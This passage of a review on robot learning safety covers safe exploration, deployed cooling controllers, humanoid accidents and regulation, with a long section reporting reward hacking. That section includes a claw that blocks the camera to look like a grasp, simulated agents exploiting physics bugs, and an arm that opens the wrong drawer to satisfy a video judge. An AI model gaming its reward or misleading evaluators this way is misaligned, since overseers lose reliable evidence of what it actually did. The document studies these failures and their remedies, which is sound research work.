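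Another rule came from an operator, who told the agent to stand the mobile robot up before lifting a bucket, after the robot had overloaded its wrist by lifting one while squatting. The agent saved this instruction with its program for lifting buckets.

Engineers can read such a rule, correct it and copy it to another robot, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network. But the agent wrote the rules about the cabinet and the camera only after the collisions. Each rule also covers only the cause that the agent identified, so checking the area swept by the base doesn't prevent a raised arm from hitting a lamp. The evidence is also anecdotal, because Huang and colleagues describe what happened before and after each rule but don't compare collision rates with and without the rules.

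### Hazards that somebody has to name

In each of the reinforcement-learning experiments, people decided beforehand what counted as harm. They defined it by force and forbidden regions for the motherboard, and by collision energy for the race cars. If the USB cable had pulled a cup of coffee off the bench, the safety label would have stayed at 0. SEVI's uncertainty rule might react to a cup that was absent from the training scenes, but only if the cup was visible to the cameras and looked different enough from those scenes.

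The tasks were also mild. Apart from the walking robot and the cars, the learning policies worked on or near a tabletop, and the object in the experiment with the wall was only assumed to be fragile. No experiment measured the risk to a bystander. We also cannot rank the methods by safety, because one study counts falls and the others measure unsafe events, time steps in failure, collision energy or the operator's share of control.

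No method eliminated bad events without strong assumptions. The walking robot went 74 minutes without a fall, but only with a hand-tuned trigger set and a controller that could already balance. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that some prior knowledge is necessary, because a learner that starts with no information about the physics can't guarantee that every step of its training will be safe. They greatly reduced falls in simulation, but they don't present this as proof that training on hardware is practical, because learning from scratch still takes too many trials.

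SEVI's arm had about 45 unsafe events in nine hours of training. Better methods may lower such rates further, but showing that they are low will take far more robot time. To establish with 95% confidence that unsafe events happen less than once per 1,000 hours, engineers would need about 3,000 hours without one.

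## Experiments in which robots optimise a faulty measure of success

The robots in the hardware experiments mostly had sound goals, and the engineers had to let them practise without accidents. But a robot with a faulty reward can learn the wrong behaviour even if it has no accidents in training. The best-known example is a simulated claw from 2017.

### The claw in front of the camera

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case as one of 26 surprising results from machine learning. The researchers wanted to train a robot without writing a reward by hand. At intervals, the software showed a person two short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the person chose the one that came closer to the goal. The software inferred a reward from these choices and used it to train the policy.

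In one task, a robot claw had to grasp an object. The person evaluating it saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not judge depth well, so the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The result doesn't require an intention to deceive. If a real grasp looks the same on screen as a claw placed between the camera and the object, people will approve of both, and a robot that starts with random movements is far more likely to find that position than a firm grip.

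Dharna and colleagues distinguish errors in the score, as with the claw, from errors in the environment, where the score is reasonable but the simulator allows something the designers thought impossible. Simulated agents playing hide-and-seek, for instance, could apply a force to themselves even when off the ground, so the seekers learned to jump onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall.

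One team rewarded a simulated humanoid for finding many different gaits, classified by the share of time each foot touched the ground. Simulators usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops too low, but the team removed this rule. The team expected zero contact to be impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

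A search run on real hardware can exploit physical effects that nobody modelled, even though it has no simulator bugs to exploit. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary search configured real circuits that were supposed to oscillate 25,000 times a second. The researchers had left out the capacitors that normally set the frequency, and they scored the output over samples of only 2 milliseconds. Some circuits scored well by acting as radio receivers and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

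These cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often. The collection includes them because they are surprising, and it doesn't count the training runs in which nothing odd occurred.

### Hand-written formulas and success classifiers

Many robots still train on a hand-written reward formula, like the driving rewards that gave a crash a higher score than a parked car. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions a robot that has to stack blocks and earns reward for the height of a block's bottom face. The robot may learn to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

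In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) observed a similar failure on a real arm that had to drape a cloth over a box. When the reward measured only the gripper's distance from a goal position, the arm learned to move the gripper there in a straight line without draping the cloth.

A *success classifier* replaces the formula with a neural network that estimates from a camera image the probability p that the task is complete. The robot's reward is log p, which is 0 when p is 100%, about −0.7 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. The user only has to supply example images.

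The policy can reach scenes unlike any of the classifier's training examples, where the classifier's estimate may be badly wrong. If one unfamiliar image in a thousand produces a false "success", a robot that sees 25,000 such images will encounter about 25 false positives, and training will make the movements that led to them more likely. High average accuracy is therefore not enough to prevent this problem, as is also the case with a learned safety filter.

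One of two remedies that Singh and colleagues tested is to keep retraining the classifier with images from the robot's own practice as examples of failure. If the policy learns to reach a state that the classifier wrongly classifies as success, images of that state accumulate among the failures and its score drops. Images of real successes are also labelled as failures, but the user's examples of success counteract this.

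The software can also ask a person whether the task is complete. At regular intervals, it showed the user the image that the classifier had rated most likely to show success since the last question. It chose this image rather than the ones the classifier was least certain about, because the false positives that attract the robot are those the classifier rates highly.

The user supplied 80 images of success for each task, and the robot practised for 90 minutes to four hours. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

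| Task on a real arm | Plain classifier | Own images as failures | 25 to 75 questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Exploitation may not explain all of the plain classifier's failures. In a simulated door-opening task, nearly every run also failed with a correct reward that only distinguished success from failure, which gives an untrained robot little guidance. The remedies may have helped partly by making the reward change more gradually as the robot approached its goal.

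Asking people questions also helps only if the image shows what actually happened. A person who saw the claw lined up with the object would have answered "yes".

### Video models as judges

The newest option is a general reward model, a large network that takes a video of the robot and the instruction as input and scores the result. It needs no examples of the particular task.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined such judges in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* while training models that generate videos of robots. One judge gave 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality to a clip in which something blocked the view of a physical defect. Another gave a clip with hardly any movement 2.76 out of 5 for how well it matched the instruction. The blocked view is similar to the claw example, although these videos were generated and did not show real robots.

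Their own judge first describes the video without being given the instruction, then compares the description with a fixed list of requirements. It gives no reward if an essential part of the task isn't visible, so the claw would not have been rewarded. They refined the system on 180 sample videos and acknowledge that its results on those videos don't show how well it would work on new ones.

### The wrong drawer

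In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot trains against a video judge. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further without opening the middle one, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure.

The robot started with a policy that had not trained against any learned reward. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-object error in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts at the task. Luo and colleagues compared several rewards:

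- Robometer, which looks at eight frames of the video and estimates the probability of success
- RoboReward-8B, which grades the attempt from 1 to 5
- the training recipe published with Robometer, which rewards estimated progress and ends the attempt once Robometer is confident of success
- the simulator's own measure of how far the task was complete, which served as the true reward

They tested every trained policy on the same 512 starting situations. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

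| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The Robometer reward led to wrong-object failures 9.2 points more often than the true reward did (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0 points). All four rewards gave good success rates, so checking only the success rate would not have revealed this increase.

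The true-reward runs served as a control. They used the same starting policy, learning algorithm and number of attempts as the Robometer runs, so only the reward can explain the extra errors in the Robometer runs. Success rose even more in the true-reward runs, while wrong-object failures barely changed, so a robot can get better at pulling drawers without pulling more of the wrong ones.

The control doesn't show what is wrong with Robometer, so Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores therefore appear to depend on whether an attempt opens a drawer, but not on whether it is the drawer named in the instruction.

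### Why success and error rise together

Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and failures involving the wrong object an average of 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because in most failures the arm achieved very little. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored far above the average attempt.

Luo and colleagues use a standard result to explain the effect. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In the best policy, the share of each outcome is then proportional to

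starting share × average of e^(score/β).

For example, if all attempts with the same outcome have the same score, the remaining failures must average about 0.18 to give an overall mean of 0.32. With β = 0.5, success then rises from 17% to about 30% and wrong-object failures rise from 14% to about 23%, while attempts that achieved little become less common. Choosing the wrong drawer can become more common even if Robometer scores the right drawer higher, because the wrong drawer only has to score above the average of the attempts it can replace.

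Reward models are usually tested by how often they score a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Robometer does this 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involves the wrong object, where chance would give 50%. Because most failures are easy to recognise, the overall figure hides the model's poor performance on the few that matter.

Engineers can also use this explanation to run a check before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies and predicted the result correctly in each, making seven of the predictions before training.

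The check's most striking success came from a different task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube that lay beside a similar one. The check predicted errors in only one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated the error in the other two.

Luo and colleagues also fixed this fault by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and rendered the images again, so moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

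### The same error on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm without further training. They tested three policies for each reward, with 40 attempts per policy, and gave the starting policy 120 attempts.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 13 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
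| Trained on the true reward | 24 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Trained on re-rendered images | 22 of 120 | 13 of 120 |

The arm trained on Robometer made the wrong-object error more often than it succeeded. Its error rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than that of the arm trained on the true reward, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points. The flaw persisted on hardware and was about as strong as in simulation, though the wide interval leaves its exact size uncertain.

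The repair requires a simulator that can put objects back and redraw the scene, so a robot that trains entirely in a real kitchen couldn't use it in this form. The check before training would still work there if a person labelled the videos.

### Faulty measures outside the reward

Engineers also use numbers other than the reward to steer and judge training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) argues that these numbers can mislead engineers just as a reward can. The paper's example is a simulated humanoid whose policy grew over four stages of training. Bora found faults in four layers of the training process.

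When the robot was instructed to stand still, it received a reward of exp(−v²/0.25), where v was its drift speed in metres per second. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a robot creeping along at 0.2 metres per second still receives 0.85 out of 1. Even a slight gain in balance from stepping forward can outweigh the lost reward, and the robot crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

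The reward also left out the waist at one stage. The robot turned its waist to the 45-degree limit and kept it there for the whole test, but its logged fall rate was 2.8%, compared with 5.3% for the corrected policy.

The next layer is the *curriculum*, which makes the task harder once the robot appears to have mastered the current level. The robot was learning to lift one leg, and the software raised the level if the error in the joint angles, averaged over all joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by about 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees. Spread over ten joints, and over a movement in which the miss lasts about 30% of the time, this adds only

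1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians.

The robot passed every check while keeping both feet on the ground. Bora recommends testing the largest error instead of the average, and checking that the foot has left the floor. A curriculum that has never held the robot back should also raise suspicion.

The measurements that engineers use to judge a policy can also be misleading. During training, the robot's foot seemed to reach 61% to 69% of its target height, but only because exploration noise in the ankle tipped the foot onto its toe. Without the noise, the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

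A test of balance gave misleading results for another reason. All the simulated robots started together and received a push at the same moment, so the push always came at the same point in their stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres a second appeared to topple 88% of robots, while a push of 2.0 metres a second appeared to topple only 50%. Adding more robots would not have helped, because their strides would have been synchronised too. When Bora varied the timing, falls while walking rose steadily with the size of the push, from 3% to 47%.

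The last layer is the reference movement the robot has to imitate. In the hand-drawn leg lift, the robot's centre of mass lay 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot that copied it would fall. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a real lift. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 centimetres, and the corrected movement kept the foot clear of the ground even without a learned policy.

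These results come from a single training run in simulation, so the percentages may not apply to other robots, although the arithmetic of the averages does. The faulty push test is perhaps the most worrying result for safety, because a test at a fixed point in the stride could just as easily have made an unstable robot look steady.

### A sensor fault that rewards hard landings

Opryshko and colleagues studied a reward that becomes faulty when a sensor fails. The simulated four-legged "ant" normally earns reward for moving forward and loses some for hard contact with the ground. On a real robot, violent footfalls can overload the motion sensor and make it report too high a speed. To imitate this, the researchers added a bonus of ten times the total contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units.

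A step that just passes both thresholds therefore earns about 4,000 points, compared with about 3.5 for the speed itself. The penalty for hard contact becomes irrelevant. A robot that maximised its return would strike the ground as hard and as often as it could while keeping up its speed.

The simulator did not model broken legs or worn joints, and Opryshko and colleagues did not measure damage. But repeated impacts damage real machines, so on hardware this reward would probably favour movements that wear the robot out. In the simulation, the robot trained with the bonus also did worse at its intended task than one trained on the true reward.

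Their remedy is to check each experience whose reward differs from a learned reward model's prediction. The software trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both using its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In the ant task and two other simulated robot tasks, this kept performance close to that of training on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

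The method has to start with data free of the fault. If the bonus had been part of the reward from the beginning, the learned estimate would have included it. The method also filters only the data the robot learns from, so a real robot would already have hit the ground by the time the software discarded the record.

### When a language model writes the reward

Because hand-written rewards contain so many mistakes, engineers have tried using a language model to write them. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, and asked it for several reward functions. Their software trained a policy on each, measured how well the policy did the task and returned the results to GPT-4, which wrote improved versions.

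This search also optimises a proxy, the robot's task score in simulation. A robot can often raise that score by straining its motors, so the search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. Ma and colleagues therefore added safety instructions to the prompt. For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres a second, they asked for smooth leg movements, a steady torso about 0.34 metres above the ground and joints kept away from their limits.

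GPT-4 also set how much friction, mass and other physical properties varied during the final training, so that the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and reality. To guide this choice, the software first found the range of each property over which an initial policy still worked. The table shows results for the real robot on a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Varied physics in training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
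|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, safety instructions | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, safety instructions | GPT-4, with tested ranges (average) | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, safety instructions | GPT-4, without tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The second and third rows provide the fairest test of the safety instructions, since neither policy was trained with varied physics. The robot ran at 1.21 metres a second with the instructions and failed to walk without them. However, each search produces a single best reward function, so luck may account for part of the difference. The instructions also went well beyond "be safe" and included a good deal of human knowledge, such as the right height for the torso.

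The last row shows that a carefully designed reward is not enough to ensure safe movement. The policies in that row used the same reward function as the successful ones, but 15 of the 16 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection.

Speed and distance are also incomplete measures of safety. In another task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The policies from GPT-4's design turned the cube 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. However, they dropped it after 16.3 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

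Machine-generated rewards can also lead a program to new loopholes. Dharna and colleagues describe a program for the game NetHack that earned extra reward for what a language model considered progress. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which sometimes made a nearby monster look like the Oracle, and the game's software counted this as success. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the extra reward made the program explore more thoroughly. The later drawer experiment adds evidence from robots, using rewards that a model calculates directly from video. There, the error lies in the model's judgement rather than in code that an engineer could read.

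### Which failures would do damage

Few of these experiments measured harm, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each failure works.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Likely effect on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Claw lined up with the camera | Simulation | Wasted practice |
| Cloth not draped over the box | Real arm | Wasted practice |
| Wrong drawer opened | Simulation and real arm | Wasted effort, or harm if the object matters |
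| Humanoid sliding on its hips | Simulation | Scraped and overloaded parts |
| Waist held at its limit | Simulation | Strain on the joint and its motor |
| Bonus for hard contact | Simulation | Damage to the legs and the floor |
| Jerky running | Real four-legged robot | Motor shutdowns and possible falls |

The failures that would damage the robot involve force, speed or the limits of its joints. Misleading a camera is usually harmless unless someone relies on the result, for instance by letting go of a load because the robot seems to be holding it. The consequences of confusing two objects depend on the objects. Opening the wrong drawer wastes a few seconds, but turning the wrong knob on a cooker could start a fire.

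Little is known about how often such failures carry over from simulation to hardware. Of these experiments, only the drawer study trained policies in simulation on both a faulty and a true reward and then compared them on a real robot. Its nine policies all did the same task on the same type of arm, which is far too little evidence to establish a general rate.

The cause of a fault gives some indication of whether it will carry over from simulation to a real robot. A policy trained on a faulty score can still pursue the wrong result, since a real cabinet also has an upper drawer. A trick that relies on impossible physics, such as riding a box by pushing on thin air, should fail on a real robot, and the policy may then do something nobody has tested. The four-legged robot trained without safety instructions used the reward that scored best in its simulated search, but it covered no distance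 on the real track.

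## Deployed machines and accident records

Robots that work in warehouses or perform in shopping centres have usually finished learning. They explored in a simulator, where a fall damages nothing, so an accident in public must have a cause other than exploration, such as a flawed reward, a difference between the simulator and reality, or an operator's mistake. A few deployed systems do keep exploring, and the best documented ones control the cooling of large buildings.

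### Walking policies that no longer explore

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, describes the usual approach for walking robots. Figure simulated thousands of copies of its robot at once, each with slightly different physical properties, and exposed them to uneven ground, slips, trips and shoves. This gave the policy years of simulated practice in a few hours. The reward had terms for imitating human walking, keeping to the commanded speed, saving power and withstanding disturbances. Figure then ran the policy on its real robots without further tuning, while a fast torque controller corrected for errors in how the simulation modeled the motors.

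If a policy is fixed before deployment, exploration cannot cause later accidents, but a faulty reward or poor transfer from simulation still can. Figure states that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". All ten robots in its demonstration ran the same network, which makes them easy to update but means they share any fault. A type of floor that makes one robot slip will probably make the others slip too. Figure's account does not give the number of falls or hours walked.

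Published research contains little information about such rates either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey, grades projects from Level 0, tested only in simulation, to Level 5, used in commercial products. According to the survey, many papers describe only a single real-world trial. Schoellig and colleagues mention methods that keep adapting the policy while the robot is in use, so a deployed policy is not always fixed.

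### Cooling plants that keep learning

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. Their program, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plants that produce cold water for air conditioning at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which equipment to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used.

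On its own, this reward is badly misspecified, because a plant uses the least energy when it is switched off. Limits had to supply the rest of the true objective. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on the commands and 24 on later sensor readings. The program could guarantee that a command respected the first set, but it could only predict whether the readings would stay within the second. Each decision took the following steps:

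1. The program generated up to 100,000 commands that respected the limits on commands.
2. Several neural networks predicted the energy use and the sensor readings that would follow each command.
3. The program discarded a command if, for any limited reading, the average prediction plus a margin exceeded the limit. The margin was a multiple of the standard deviation among the networks.
4. It usually chose the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. Some of the time it explored instead, and then it favoured commands whose energy use the networks disagreed about.
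5. The building's own control software checked the command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C, and the networks predict 7.4 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. Adding a margin of one standard deviation gives 7.8 °C, so the command passes. Adding two gives 8.2 °C, so the program discards it. Uncertainty about whether a command will respect a limit always counts against it, but uncertainty about its energy use can count in its favour, so the program explores ways to save energy without deliberately testing how warm the building can get.

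The software retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far, so the policy kept changing while it ran the plant. The original paper also describes deliberate exploration on the real equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is therefore only partly right when it describes the agent as trained offline because exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe.

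For three months at each site, the reinforcement learning controller BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. At the site for which they show the sensor limits, BCOOLER stayed within them about as often as the rule-based controller did.

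A cooling plant suits reinforcement learning because it is slow. The five minutes between its commands are 15,000 times as long as the 20 milliseconds between a robot arm's, so software or a person has time to step in, and a room that gets too warm can cool down again. Switching a chiller on and off too often can do lasting damage, but a simple rule prevents this by limiting each chiller to one switch every two hours.

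### What went wrong in the plants

The paper reports no injuries or wrecked equipment. The most instructive fault it describes is that the networks predicted energy use without taking the program's own commands into account. The early data came from the rule-based controller, which kept many settings the same. The networks could therefore predict the recorded energy use accurately from the weather and demand alone, but they could not predict how a different command would change it.

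Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks on cases with known answers. For example, running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. They built a few dozen such tests and relied mainly on them, rather than on the average prediction error, to decide whether to deploy a new version. After they chose the networks' inputs more carefully, the predictions still missed the effect of certain pumps that use a lot of power. They addressed this by training only on BCOOLER's exploratory data and discarding roughly ten times as much data from the old controller.

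The limits also caused problems. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other, which left the program with no permitted command. Several times, the limits ruled out a command that the old controller had used and that BCOOLER would also have chosen. The researchers also found it very hard to get managers to quantify how bad a violation would be, a difficulty that designers of penalties share.

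Limits depend on correct sensor data. Some sensors stuck on one value, drifted over months or jumped after recalibration, and some reported in different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these errors, but staff found others only by watching the system closely or noticing that it was no longer controlling the plant.

Whether to run one fewer chiller was too hard to learn in the time available, because the two-hour rule meant the program would have had to predict two hours ahead whether the remaining chillers would be enough. The researchers wrote a rule for this decision by hand and left the learned part to plan 15 minutes ahead.

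The trials ended with a better controller, but the team had no time to test the precautions separately, so the results don't show which ones mattered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues, who include Google staff, write that their algorithm is similar to the one used there.

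*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites another deployment, in which a policy trained on recorded data saved 14% to 21% of the energy in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that, for cooling as a whole, the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

### Kicks, crashes and a closed door

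Most records of incidents involving robots that move among people are videos and news reports. The table lists six incidents and the documented cause of each.

| Incident | Basis of the account | Documented cause |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid kicks a boy, Urumqi, June 2026 | Video, parents, press | No barrier |
| Humanoid kicks a girl, Xiangyang, November 2025 | Science museum and local authorities | Staff misjudged the safe distance |
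| Humanoid knocks over an elderly person, Chengdu, February 2026 | Press | No barrier; nothing on why it left its path |
| Sprinting humanoid breaks, Beijing, August 2026 | Unverified video | None |
| Humanoid loses part of a leg, Hangzhou, October 2026 | Video, press | None |
| Robot arm injures a worker, United States, February 2019 | Workplace-safety regulator | Worker inside the guarded area |

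The best-known incident happened at an amusement park in Urumqi, where a humanoid robot in a clown wig, apparently a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing martial arts when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. *Shanghai Daily*, quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, reported that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother thought the staff were slow to react. According to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the park had put up no solid barrier and many children were standing close to the robot.

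In a subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) attributes to engineers the claim that the robot was working "as intended", but the article neither names nor quotes an engineer. The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot and that it was not acting on its own, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but an article in Futurism also implies that the robot was under remote control.

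If the parents are right, the robot may have kicked as commanded, and the mistake was giving the command with a child in range. A learned policy may have kept the robot balanced on one leg during the kick. There is no published evidence of a fault in the policy's reward, and no sign that it was exploring.

The injury in Xiangyang was worse, and its cause is better established. A five-year-old girl was visiting a science museum with her kindergarten when a Unitree robot raised its leg and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. Local authorities said staff were testing the robot for a show that had not yet opened and misjudged the safe distance (Yangcheng Evening News, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解*, 2026). The museum told reporters that the operator had also mishandled the robot. A museum official said the operator was still in training, according to China Newsweek,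 and the family never received the training records it asked for.

The collision in Chengdu is the one most likely to have involved the robot's own software. A humanoid about 1.6 metres tall suddenly left its planned path, moved towards the audience and knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who suffered bruising. Nobody has published the cause, which could have been a faulty sensor, a lost radio link, an operator's error or a policy that worked poorly on the real floor.

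*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of the August crash, which happened during practice runs for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. A humanoid robot sprinted past the finish line without slowing down, hit a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. No people were hurt. Landymore could not confirm that the video was authentic, although footage from several angles suggests that it was. The crash is not evidence of dangerous exploration, because the robot was practising for a race, not training a policy.

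The video does not show whether the reward was at fault, and nobody has published the reward. If training counted speed only up to the finish line, the policy would have had no reason to learn to brake, which would be a scope error in Pan and colleagues' terms. But a late command to stop or too short a run-off would look the same on video. The cause of the Hangzhou accident is also unknown. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, one day after its unveiling, and that the company did not respond to questions.

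The sixth incident involves an ordinary industrial machine, and the official record does not mention machine learning. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, is based on a file from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. On 5 February 2019, a worker went inside the machine to look for a fault in a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured the worker's intestines.

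An interlock normally stops a machine while its door is open, so closing the door from the inside would have removed that protection. The injury was more serious than either of the kicks. It shows that a machine without a learned policy can badly hurt someone even with its fence in place, because the fence does not protect a person who is inside it.

### A humanoid that kneels

A robot meant to share an aisle with people can't be fenced off, so it needs a *safe fallback*, a state it can always reach and in which it can do little harm. Stopping is not enough for a humanoid, because it can fall when it loses power and may still cause harm on the ground. Futurism reports that another G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in 2026 and kept thrashing its limbs on the ground, bloodying a man's nose.

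*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a new humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to watch for people. Depending on what it detects, it moves out of the way, stands still or sits down. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

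By a rough calculation, a humanoid that falls from its knees releases about half as much energy as one that falls from standing. Suppose a robot weighs 32 kilograms, about as much as a G1, and its centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the floor when it stands, 40 when it kneels and 10 when it lies flat. A fall releases about 190 joules from standing and 95 from kneeling. A kneeling robot also rests on a larger area, so it may not fall at all if the power goes off. Kneeling can therefore do for a humanoid what stopping does for a car in driving simulations, where it makes safety filters work so well.

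Digit 5's kneeling fallback is safe once the robot is down, but getting there is difficult, and the software that keeps the robot upright has to work throughout. If kneeling takes two seconds (an invented figure), a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time. A robot in an open hall can detect someone at that distance, but at a blind corner the person may already be closer. Digit 5 can also lift 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), and if it is holding a heavy box, it has to keep its balance as it kneels and avoid dropping the box on anyone.

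As with any strict safety filter, frequent kneeling also limits how much work the robot does. A robot that knelt whenever somebody passed would get little done in a busy aisle. Standing still or stepping aside interrupts the work less, but leaves the robot on its feet. The video shows how the fallback is meant to work but doesn't establish its reliability, and Tangermann gives no figures on how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person or how long it takes to kneel.

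### Rules for behaviour that changes

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, includes rules for machines that learn. They apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can act with some autonomy. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the machine stays within its defined task and space and people can correct it at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions. If a safety component relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess its compliance instead of only declaring it.

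These terms fit a controller like BCOOLER, which relearned every day, better than a walking policy that no longer changes. The stricter assessment also covers only the parts that perform safety functions. Engineers can keep those parts separate from the learned policy in a factory arm, but they can hardly do so in a humanoid, whose policy has to keep it upright while it kneels. Ding and colleagues ran into the same problem.

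*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, before the standards for such work are ready.

Robot shows in China have no common standard, according to an amusement-park manager who spoke to China Newsweek under a pseudonym. The manager's park uses trained operators, posts a safety officer at every show and clears the crowd before any large movement. Other parks put up tape or keep the robot on a stage. These precautions are all voluntary, and the manager said operators don't know how much is enough.

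### Rates, causes and viral videos

To compare the safety of machines, we need to know both how many accidents they had and how many hours or miles they operated. Records for driverless cars come closest to including both. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, but a difference that large over so many miles is unlikely to be due to chance.

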